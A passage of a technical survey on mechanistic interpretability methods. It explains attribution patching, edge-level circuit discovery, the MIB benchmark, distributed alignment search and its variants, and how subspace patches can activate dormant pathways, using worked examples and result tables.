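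One cause of false negatives is the flat attention curve in the example above, which affects patches of queries and keys. The solution is to calculate the new attention weights exactly, by combining the source run's queries with the base run's keys or the reverse, and then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the example, this uses the true change of −0.724 and leaves only the later layers to the linear estimate. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. It removed most of the false negatives on attention components in Pythia-12B.

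The other cause is cancellation between the routes by which a unit affects the output. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a true effect of +0.2. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect part by 25%, making it −1.0, the estimated total is zero.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. In a 12-layer model, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives our neuron an estimate of 1.0, while dropping any other layer still gives zero. They add up the absolute values and divide by the number of layers minus one, which gives $1.0/11 \approx 0.09$. This is less than the true effect but enough to move the neuron off the bottom of the list. GradDrop requires one extra backward pass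 per layer.

The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is mixed. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of the neurons that GradDrop recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if an indirect effect cancelled most of the direct one. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused the miss, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled each other.

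### Comparing the methods and limiting what they miss

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the units with the largest true effects and confirm them by patching. They used Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested patching units in random order, in blocks, and in nested blocks. They also tested patching random sets of units and comparing the average effect of the sets that include a given unit with the average of those that don't.

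Attribution patching beat all of these, and AtP\* usually found the remaining units with less compute. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective with two unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because a unit whose effects cancel on one pair often shows up on another. The AtP\* paper therefore recommends AtP\* for a single pair, the attention correction alone for heads over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. The paper compares how the methods rank units, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

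They can also put an upper limit on what AtP\* has missed:

1. Set aside the units with the highest estimates, 1,024 in their experiments.
2. Patch many random sets of the remaining units and record each set's effect.
3. For each remaining unit, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it.
4. Use a statistical test to find the smallest effect size that they can rule out for all the remaining units at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

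Testing more random sets tightens the limit. In one experiment, the limit fell fairly early to the largest effect of any missed unit. The calculation assumes that the effects of units roughly add up. It covers only the effect of patching each unit alone, so it can miss units that can replace each other.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the nonlinear response of the whole network after the patched unit. They estimate this from the second derivative $H$ of the output measure and define a reliability score for each unit:

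$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}, \qquad \delta = h_s - h_b$$

A score near zero means the linear estimate is probably good, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The attention weight in our example scores about 3. Adding the second-order term changes the estimate from −0.040 to −0.158, still far from −0.724. But if we divide the distance into five steps and correct at each one, we get −0.745.

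In Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The advantage over ordinary patching is less clear, because each correction applies to only one unit and takes a forward pass and two backward passes per step, while patching that unit takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. For a short list of suspect heads, patching seems simpler.

### Searching over connections

A list of important heads doesn't show how they work together. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, searches for the connections instead. It starts with all the connections between heads and MLP layers, patches them one at a time, and removes those that change the output by less than a threshold, leaving the circuit.

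ACDC removes connections as it goes, so it tests later ones in a partly patched model. This helps when two connections can replace each other, because once ACDC has removed one, the other becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. The order of the tests determines which of the two it keeps.

Each test takes a forward pass. With one test per connection, the number of passes should grow at most with about the square of the number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the compute required grows exponentially with the number of components, which seems too pessimistic. Even so, testing every connection in GPT-2 small once takes 32,491 passes.

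Their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies the gradient estimate to connections. It multiplies the change in what one component sends to another by the gradient at the receiving component, takes the absolute value, and keeps the connections with the highest scores. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. EAP doesn't work with KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is at its minimum before any patch, so its gradients there are all zero.

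Syed and colleagues tested how well each method ranks the connections in circuits that people had found by hand. EAP did best on two of three tasks, and ACDC did best on the third when it used KL divergence. On the one task where they compared EAP's scores with actual patches, the scores were about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27% of their variation. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than EAP alone.

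Agreement with a manual circuit may be the wrong target. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual circuit for the name task. Its faithfulness was 0%, meaning that it reproduced none of the behaviour on its own. The corresponding circuit for a task that asks for a later year reached 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail because a few connections are missing.

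EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the base and source values instead of taking it only at the base value. In the attention example, averaging the slope at the middle of each of five equal steps gives an estimate of −0.731, close to the true −0.724. On subject-verb agreement, circuits of about 250 connections were faithful when found by EAP-IG or actual patching, but not when found by EAP.

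There are two common versions. One moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other, and with five steps it takes about five times as much computation as EAP. The other moves the activations of one layer at a time, so the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers.

### The MIB benchmark

In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compare such methods on the same tasks and models. The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for variables within a single state. In the circuit track, each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark tests circuits that contain from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Everything outside the circuit takes its values from the source run.

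If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits perform the task well. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that make the right answer less likely can do better than the full model. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means the circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of those components. The table gives CMD for some of the methods.

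| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

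EAP-IG with changing inputs did best on average over both scores. Surprisingly, patching each connection did much worse on Qwen, even though it measures the exact effects that the gradients only approximate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may partly explain the result. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

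Whole components do poorly partly because the benchmark measures a circuit's size by counting each included component as all of its outgoing connections. By the count used for GPT-2 small above, a head in layer 0 has 409 of these, or 1.3% of the total, so the smallest circuits can't include it.

The scores barely reflect how well a method finds small circuits, though these are the ones a person could hope to understand. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the integral's range. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behavior with up to 3% of the connections and all of it with more, the method would still get an excellent CMD of 0.03. In GPT-2 small, 3% is almost 1,000 connections.

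*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to remove. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this average reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with changing inputs, and CMD was 0.03 for both.

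Another team resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. This method got some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 on the name task in Qwen, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG with changing inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure. They did not compare running times, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

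### Training the model to have smaller circuits

Training can also change a model so that there is less to search. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each attention link between two positions a gate that is either open or shut. They trained existing models further to keep as few gates open as possible while holding the prediction error near its original level. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the links stayed open and the prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open and the error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

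To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues patched each unit separately, ranked the units by effect, and counted how many top units they needed to explain 90% of the logit difference. On tasks such as the name task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. Having fewer heads explains only part of the larger reduction in connections. If the number of connections grew with the square of the number of heads, 4.5 times fewer heads would mean only about 20 times fewer connections.

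These circuits belong to the retrained models. The 9 heads show that a model with nearly the same prediction error as the original GPT-2 can copy letters with few heads, but the original may do it differently. Draye and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens, so its circuits for longer texts might not shrink as much.

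## Finding a subspace to patch

A model's architecture defines its heads and neurons, so researchers can list them and test each one. But the model may encode a variable such as name order along a direction that matches no head or neuron. A state of 768 numbers has infinitely many directions, so researchers learn the direction from examples instead of testing every one.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show why this matters. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output True only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

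$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and the output is True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

To test whether neuron 1 represents the first input and neuron 2 the second, we take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input, and patch neuron 1. If so, the patched network has a 1 for both inputs and should output True. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs False. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives the state (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the network outputs True. The network represents its inputs separately, but along axes rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes. This layer has no nonlinearity, so its neuron axes are as arbitrary as the axes of the residual stream.

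The neuron patch gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source inputs, so a few tests might not reveal the mistake. The predicted answer is False for 12 of the 16, so even a patch that always produced False would be right 75% of the time.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues' method for finding such directions is distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns which subspace to patch so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts:

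1. State the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables. For the name task, it might have one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second, and a rule that the answer is the name in the other place.
2. Choose a site in the network and the number of dimensions $k$ for the variable.
3. Start with $k$ random orthonormal directions, the columns of $P$.
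4. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the causal model on the base input, but give the variable the value it has for the source input. The result is the predicted answer $y^*$.
5. Run the network on the base input with its state patched along $P$, and measure how much probability it gives to $y^*$.
6. Adjust $P$ by gradient descent to raise this probability, keep its columns orthonormal, and return to step 4 with new inputs.

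The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L(P) = -\sum \log p\big(y^* \mid h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)$$

where the sum runs over the pairs of inputs. If the hypothesis has two variables, each gets its own block of columns, and the two blocks can take their values from different source runs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs whose output matches the predicted answer:

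$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\hat y_n = y^*_n\big]$$

Here $\hat y_n$ is the network's answer in the $n$-th patched run, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 100% means the causal model predicts the network's answer in every patched run in the sample. Lower values are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the score for guessing depends on how often the causal model predicts each answer.

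### The equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons until it solved the task perfectly.

The natural hypothesis is that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C), for which the answer is False, and the left pair of the source input doesn't match. Copying the left pair's variable from the source means that both pairs now count as unequal, so the predicted answer is True. Geiger and colleagues also tested a hypothesis with only the left pair's variable, and one in which the network stores the first object and does everything else at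 the end. All three causal models solve the task, so the network's ordinary answers can't distinguish between them.

| Variables in the hypothesis | Dimensions for each | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1 | 88% | 51% | 50% |
| Both equalities | 8 | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only | 8 | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First object | 8 | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The entries are interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and guessing gives about 50%. Searching over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60% for both equalities in layer 1, while taking the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%. So the first layer represents the two equalities, but not on separate neurons.

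These results are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, because the rotation matrix has only 256 entries and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 640,000 examples.

A subspace can have perfect IIA and still store something other than the hypothesized variable. A second experiment used a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The hypothesized variable was whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with 100% IIA in layer 9. Running DAS again inside this subspace to find the identity of a single word gave 97% to 98% IIA, so the subspace mostly stores the two words, and later layers can compute the relation from them. In the equality network, the same check for the first object stayed at 51%, which supports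 the claim that the network represents the relation itself.

### Choices in the search

DAS needs a separate training run for every site. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a common procedure of learning one direction in the residual stream at each layer and position of a sentence template. This produces the same kind of map as whole-state patching. HyperDAS, a later version, trains a second network to pick the position, according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026).

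The number of dimensions in the subspace affects how many values there are to learn and what a successful patch means. In a state of 4,096 numbers, a single direction has 4,096 values to learn, while a full rotation matrix has 16.8 million. A patch over more dimensions also copies more of the source state.

The training pairs have to penalise a patch that copies more than the intended information. If the base and source inputs differ only in name order, a patch that copies the whole state does as well as one that copies only name order. If they also differ in topic, the two patches can score differently, provided that the topic affects the answer. The loss also matters because it defines success for the search and can influence the size of the measured effect.

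A test set should contain something new, such as new entities or new sentences. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses one split with new entities in familiar sentences and another with familiar entities in new sentences, and a direction could pass only one of these tests.

As another check, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains a control for each direction on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped, and repeats both with five random starting points. If the search did equally well with the flipped labels, its success with the correct ones would be weak evidence that it had found a variable the model uses.

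### Learning the size of the subspace

To find the right number of dimensions, one would in principle have to run DAS with every size from 1 to the width of the state. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the directions. It rotates the whole state with a matrix $R$ and gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight

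$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ and close to 0 elsewhere. The patched state mixes the two runs according to these weights:

$$R^{-1}\big((1 - M) \circ R h_b + M \circ R h_s\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A coordinate can be partly patched, so gradient descent can move the boundaries. The temperature $\beta$ falls during training, which makes the edges sharper, and for testing the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

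They applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca should answer "Yes" if the amount is in the range and "No" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four causal models, searching in seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt.

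| Hypothesis or test | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 85% | 90% |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 85% | 86% |
| Midpoint of the range | 85% | 70% |
| The range stored as one variable | 85% | 72% |
| Lower limit, tested on a new price range | 95% | 95% |
| Both limits, irrelevant text added | 84% | 83% |
| Both limits, answers "True" and "False" | 84% | 83% |

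The hypotheses in the first two rows clearly do better. A random rotation scores about 50% on these and about 60% on the midpoint and the single range variable, so the latter two gain much less from training. The last three rows show results for subspaces learned in one setting and tested in another. A subspace learned for the range from $5.49 to $8.49 also worked for $2.51 to $5.51, which suggests that it represents the result of a comparison rather than particular prices. When the answers were "True" and "False", IIA fell mainly in the top layers at the last token, where the state probably already contains the word that Alpaca is about to output.

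In successful runs, a variable took up only 5% to 10% of the dimensions, but in a state of 4,096 numbers that is about 200 to 400 directions for one yes-or-no variable. The highest IIA is also the best result across many sites and three random starts.

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. They found subspaces with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). They even found subspaces that made the model output "dog" and "give". IIA for the random model fell to 0% in all the transfer tests, so these tests were better than the original score at separating real results from chance.

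Boundless DAS doesn't always find a subspace that works. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. Patching the learned subspaces, which covered 52% and 51% of the dimensions, produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out cases. Accuracy was also below 10% on the tuning data, so poor generalisation doesn't fully explain the failure. Because neither subspace worked, their sizes aren't evidence that a carry needs half the state.

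### Other ways to find a direction

Simpler methods find directions without patching. The difference of means is the average state over prompts where a variable has one value, minus the average over prompts where it has the other. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the variable from a weighted sum of the state's numbers, and its weights give a direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the states vary most, without using the variable.

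Their results can differ even when the state has only two numbers. Let name order $F$ and topic $G$ each be 1 or −1, let the state be $(F,\, F + 5G)$, and suppose that later layers read only the first number. The base state is $(1, -4)$. If we patch in the opposite name order, the first number should become −1. The table compares a source run that differs from the base only in name order with one that also differs in topic.

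| Method | Direction | First number, only order differs | First number, order and topic differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | −1 | 4 |
| First principal component | (0.04, 1.00) | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Linear probe with the widest margin | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The difference of means works when the topic stays the same. When the topic changes too, the patch copies part of the topic and pushes the first number the wrong way. PCA mostly finds the topic, which varies more than the order. The probe finds the right direction here, and DAS should find one close to it if its training pairs vary the topic. If the pairs vary only the order, the difference of means works as well as the probe's direction, so DAS training would not favor the probe's.

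Probes don't always find a good subspace to patch, because they can pick up information the model never uses. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites a 2026 finding by Galeone and colleagues that directions for detecting a concept are nearly perpendicular to directions for changing the model's behaviour.

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provide a ready-made list of directions. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained one to convert a state of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features and back:

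$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping the features small. To patch a feature, we replace its value in the base run's $f$ with its value from the source run and convert the result back into a state.

The conversion is not exact, so it can change the model's behaviour even if one patches nothing. One can avoid this by adding only the changes in the chosen features to the original base state:

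$$h_b + \sum_{i \in S} (f_{i,s} - f_{i,b})\, w_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen features and $w_i$ is the column of $W_2$ for feature $i$. This resembles patching neurons, except that the columns needn't be perpendicular. The patch is therefore not a projection onto a subspace, and two features can push the state partly in the same direction.

SAE training doesn't use the hypothesis, so a researcher still has to choose the features for each variable. The researcher can use a probe or a learned mask, which specifies which features to patch and is trained on the same kind of predicted answers as DAS. The mask can also be used to select ordinary coordinates of a state or principal components.

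### Comparing the methods on RAVEL and MIB

RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, continent and language. Suppose we replace part of the state at "Paris" with the same part of the state at "Tokyo". If the patch isolates the continent, the model should output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as the language spoken there.

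Huang and colleagues score both requirements and average the results. Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the source entity's value, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. A whole-state patch that transfers every attribute gets 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso, so its final score is 50%, the same as with no patch.

On Llama 2 7B, multi-task DAS, which trains one subspace on both requirements, performed better than ordinary DAS, probes, PCA, SAEs and masks over individual coordinates.

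Mueller and colleagues included the country, continent and language of cities in the causal-variable track of the MIB benchmark. The track measures IIA, with half the tests requiring the answer to change and half requiring it to stay the same. The table also includes the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question and the carry in two-digit addition. Each entry is the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

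| Method | Continent, Gemma 2 2B | Country, Gemma 2 2B | Option position, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over coordinates | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 52 (81) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |

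DAS usually scores highest, though its lead over the coordinates is often small. For the continent in Llama, the best-layer scores are 83 for DAS and 80 for the coordinates. Mueller and colleagues expected DAS to do best because it is the only method that fits its directions to the variable. Other methods beat it on a few variables, such as the carry in Gemma, where masks over principal components or SAE features reached 44 and DAS reached 35. However, Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma results on this task to be at chance.

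SAE features did no better than the coordinates of the residual stream, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, though they are not MLP neurons. These arbitrary units may do fairly well because a mask can select many of them at once, and together they can cover much of a direction that is spread over the whole state. The comparison also favours methods that start from a known variable, while one reason to train an SAE is to find variables nobody has proposed yet. Neither benchmark tests the difference of means.

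For the name task, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position signal from the name signal in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. They measured the squared error between the logit difference the causal model predicted and the one they observed. With whole heads, the best division assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to 8.10, with errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS lowered these to 2.20 and 2.08. Masks over the coordinates did almost as well as DAS on position (2.22) but worse on the name (2.35).

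Mueller and colleagues suggest that the results on the carry may be poor because the models don't have a carry variable, or because they represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures. Arad and colleagues report that methods with nonlinear functions substantially improved results on this track in the 2025 competition based on the benchmark. But a more flexible method can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the model.

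### Maps that can align anything

DAS rotates a state, exchanges some of the coordinates and rotates back. In principle, one could replace the rotation with any invertible function, which researchers call the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this function, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, and the IIA is 100%. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

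- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, the map itself computes the algorithm's variables. It can do this because every input has its own state, which is enough to identify the input. The map writes the variables into separate coordinates, and after the exchange, the inverse map returns a state from which the network outputs the answer the algorithm predicts. IIA is then perfect even if the network solved the task in a completely different way. A rotation can't identify individual inputs like this, so the proof doesn't apply to ordinary DAS.

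To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On the equality task, IIA no longer dropped after the first layer and was nearly perfect in all three layers. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights. For the hypothesis that the network stores the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small, because the information seems to be present in the states.

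They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task. The causal model's only variable recorded whether the sentence had the form "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". At every size, the invertible network reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached perfect only once training had finished.

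This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy too, so they may also learn part of the task. Likewise, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise IIA above chance in random networks using rotations alone when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-number input.

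The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps for the name task passed the ordinary held-out test, in which the sentences were new but the names could be familiar. The maps failed when training and testing used different names. The choice of test data therefore matters more as the map becomes more flexible. Mueller and colleagues' private test set for the name task contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data, which makes it harder for a map to pass by memorising names.

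*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) responds to the objection by keeping the map linear, comparing each learned subspace with a random one, and counting only the margin over the random one as evidence. It also tests whether a subspace learned for one type of case transfers to others, because an overfitted subspace would be unlikely to transfer.

If the map is linear, DAS may miss a variable that the model represents nonlinearly. Even with a linear map, a successful patch may work through a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use.

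## How a subspace patch can activate a dormant pathway

A patch along a direction can change the output only if the base and source states differ along that direction and later components respond to the change. A direction that the model uses to carry a variable meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can also meet them by mixing two unrelated directions, one along which the states differ and one that influences the output.

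They call a direction disconnected if changing the state along it never changes the output. A direction is dormant if patching it between the inputs under study almost never changes the output, but setting it to some other value would change the output substantially. Whether a direction is dormant therefore depends on the inputs, so a direction could be dormant on the name task but in regular use on other text.

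### What the patch adds

Let $u$ be a disconnected direction and $w$ a dormant one, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The patch uses the direction halfway between them:

$$v = \frac{u + w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Let $\delta = u^\top(h_s - h_b)$ be the difference between the source and base states along $u$. In the simplest case, the two states have exactly the same value along $w$, so their difference along $v$ is $\delta/\sqrt{2}$. The patched state is then

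$$h_b + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v \;=\; h_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\delta}{2}\,w$$

The patch moves the state halfway towards the source along $u$, which has no effect. It also moves the state by the same amount along $w$, where the two runs did not differ. For example, suppose the state consists of two numbers, the first disconnected and the second dormant. If the base state is $(1, 0)$ and the source state is $(-1, 0)$, the patched state is $(0, -1)$. The disconnected number no longer distinguishes the runs, and the dormant number has a value it had in neither run.

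Patching along $u$ alone doesn't affect the output because no later component uses that value, and patching along $w$ alone changes nothing because the copied value matches the one already there. Patching the whole plane spanned by $u$ and $w$ also has no effect on the output, since it moves the state by $\delta$ along $u$ and by zero along $w$. So a patch along a single direction that combines $u$ and $w$ can change the output even when a patch of the whole plane does not.

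In an MLP layer, the hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through the matrix $W_{out}$, also called the down-projection. A direction with $W_{out}u = 0$ is therefore disconnected. Applying $W_{out}$ to the patched state gives the layer's new output:

$$W_{out}h_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,W_{out}w$$

The second term is a contribution that the layer doesn't make in either ordinary run. If $W_{out}w$ points along a direction in the residual stream that later heads read, those heads will respond as if the variable had changed.

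Makelov and colleagues also prove that mixing the two directions equally produces the largest change along $w$. If $v$ lies at an angle $\alpha$ from $u$, the change is $\delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which peaks at $\delta/2$ when the angle is 45 degrees. Even an unequal mixture, with $v$ only 20 degrees from $u$, produces 64% of the maximum.

The same thing can happen with larger subspaces. We can add any directions along which the activations hardly differ between the two runs, and the patch will have nearly the same effect, since it changes almost nothing along them. A high-dimensional state is likely to contain many such directions.

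Such a patch needn't produce an unusually long activation vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the change it makes is never longer than the difference between the two runs' activations. Checking the patched vector's length is therefore not a reliable way to detect the problem.

### Why MLP layers leave room for it

In GPT-2 small, $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer, or three quarters, are disconnected. They form the null space of $W_{out}$, the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. The share is similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where each MLP layer maps 14,336 activations to 4,096 numbers and at least 10,240 dimensions are disconnected. An attention head in GPT-2 small may have no disconnected dimensions, because its output matrix maps 64 numbers to 768.

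A large null space isn't enough. The activation along the disconnected direction must also change with the variable between runs, and the dormant direction must write something that later components use. Makelov and colleagues argue that an MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream will tend to have both kinds of direction.

The name task has this structure. MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The residual stream can carry the S-inhibition heads' signal about name order past this layer, whatever the layer does.

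The dormant direction exists because $W_{out}$ normally has full rank, so every vector in the residual stream has a combination of neurons that can write it. This includes the signal that the name movers respond to. If the layer plays no part in the task, the combination that writes this signal should hardly vary with name order.

The disconnected direction exists because the layer reads the residual stream after the S-inhibition heads have written to it, and the layer's input weights pass their signal to the neurons. The nonlinearity could destroy the signal, but in Makelov and colleagues' experiments it mostly seemed to add noise. With at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions, some direction among them is likely to distinguish the two name orders.

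This argument depends on where the layer is and hardly at all on what it learned during training. If the argument is right, every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain a direction that appears to carry their signal. Makelov and colleagues present the argument as informal, but they found such a direction in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and again when they gave the layer random weights.

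DAS is well suited to finding these directions because its loss depends only on the patched output. At a site that carries no usable signal, activating a dormant pathway may be the only way to reduce the loss.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network that copies its input. The input is a number $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is

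$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because its activation is always zero, though a nonzero activation would affect the output. The third carries the signal.

If the base input is $x = 1$ and the source input is $x = 5$, the hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. A patch that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

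| Patch | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the states differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base state. The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched the third unit, although the third unit still has its base value of 1.

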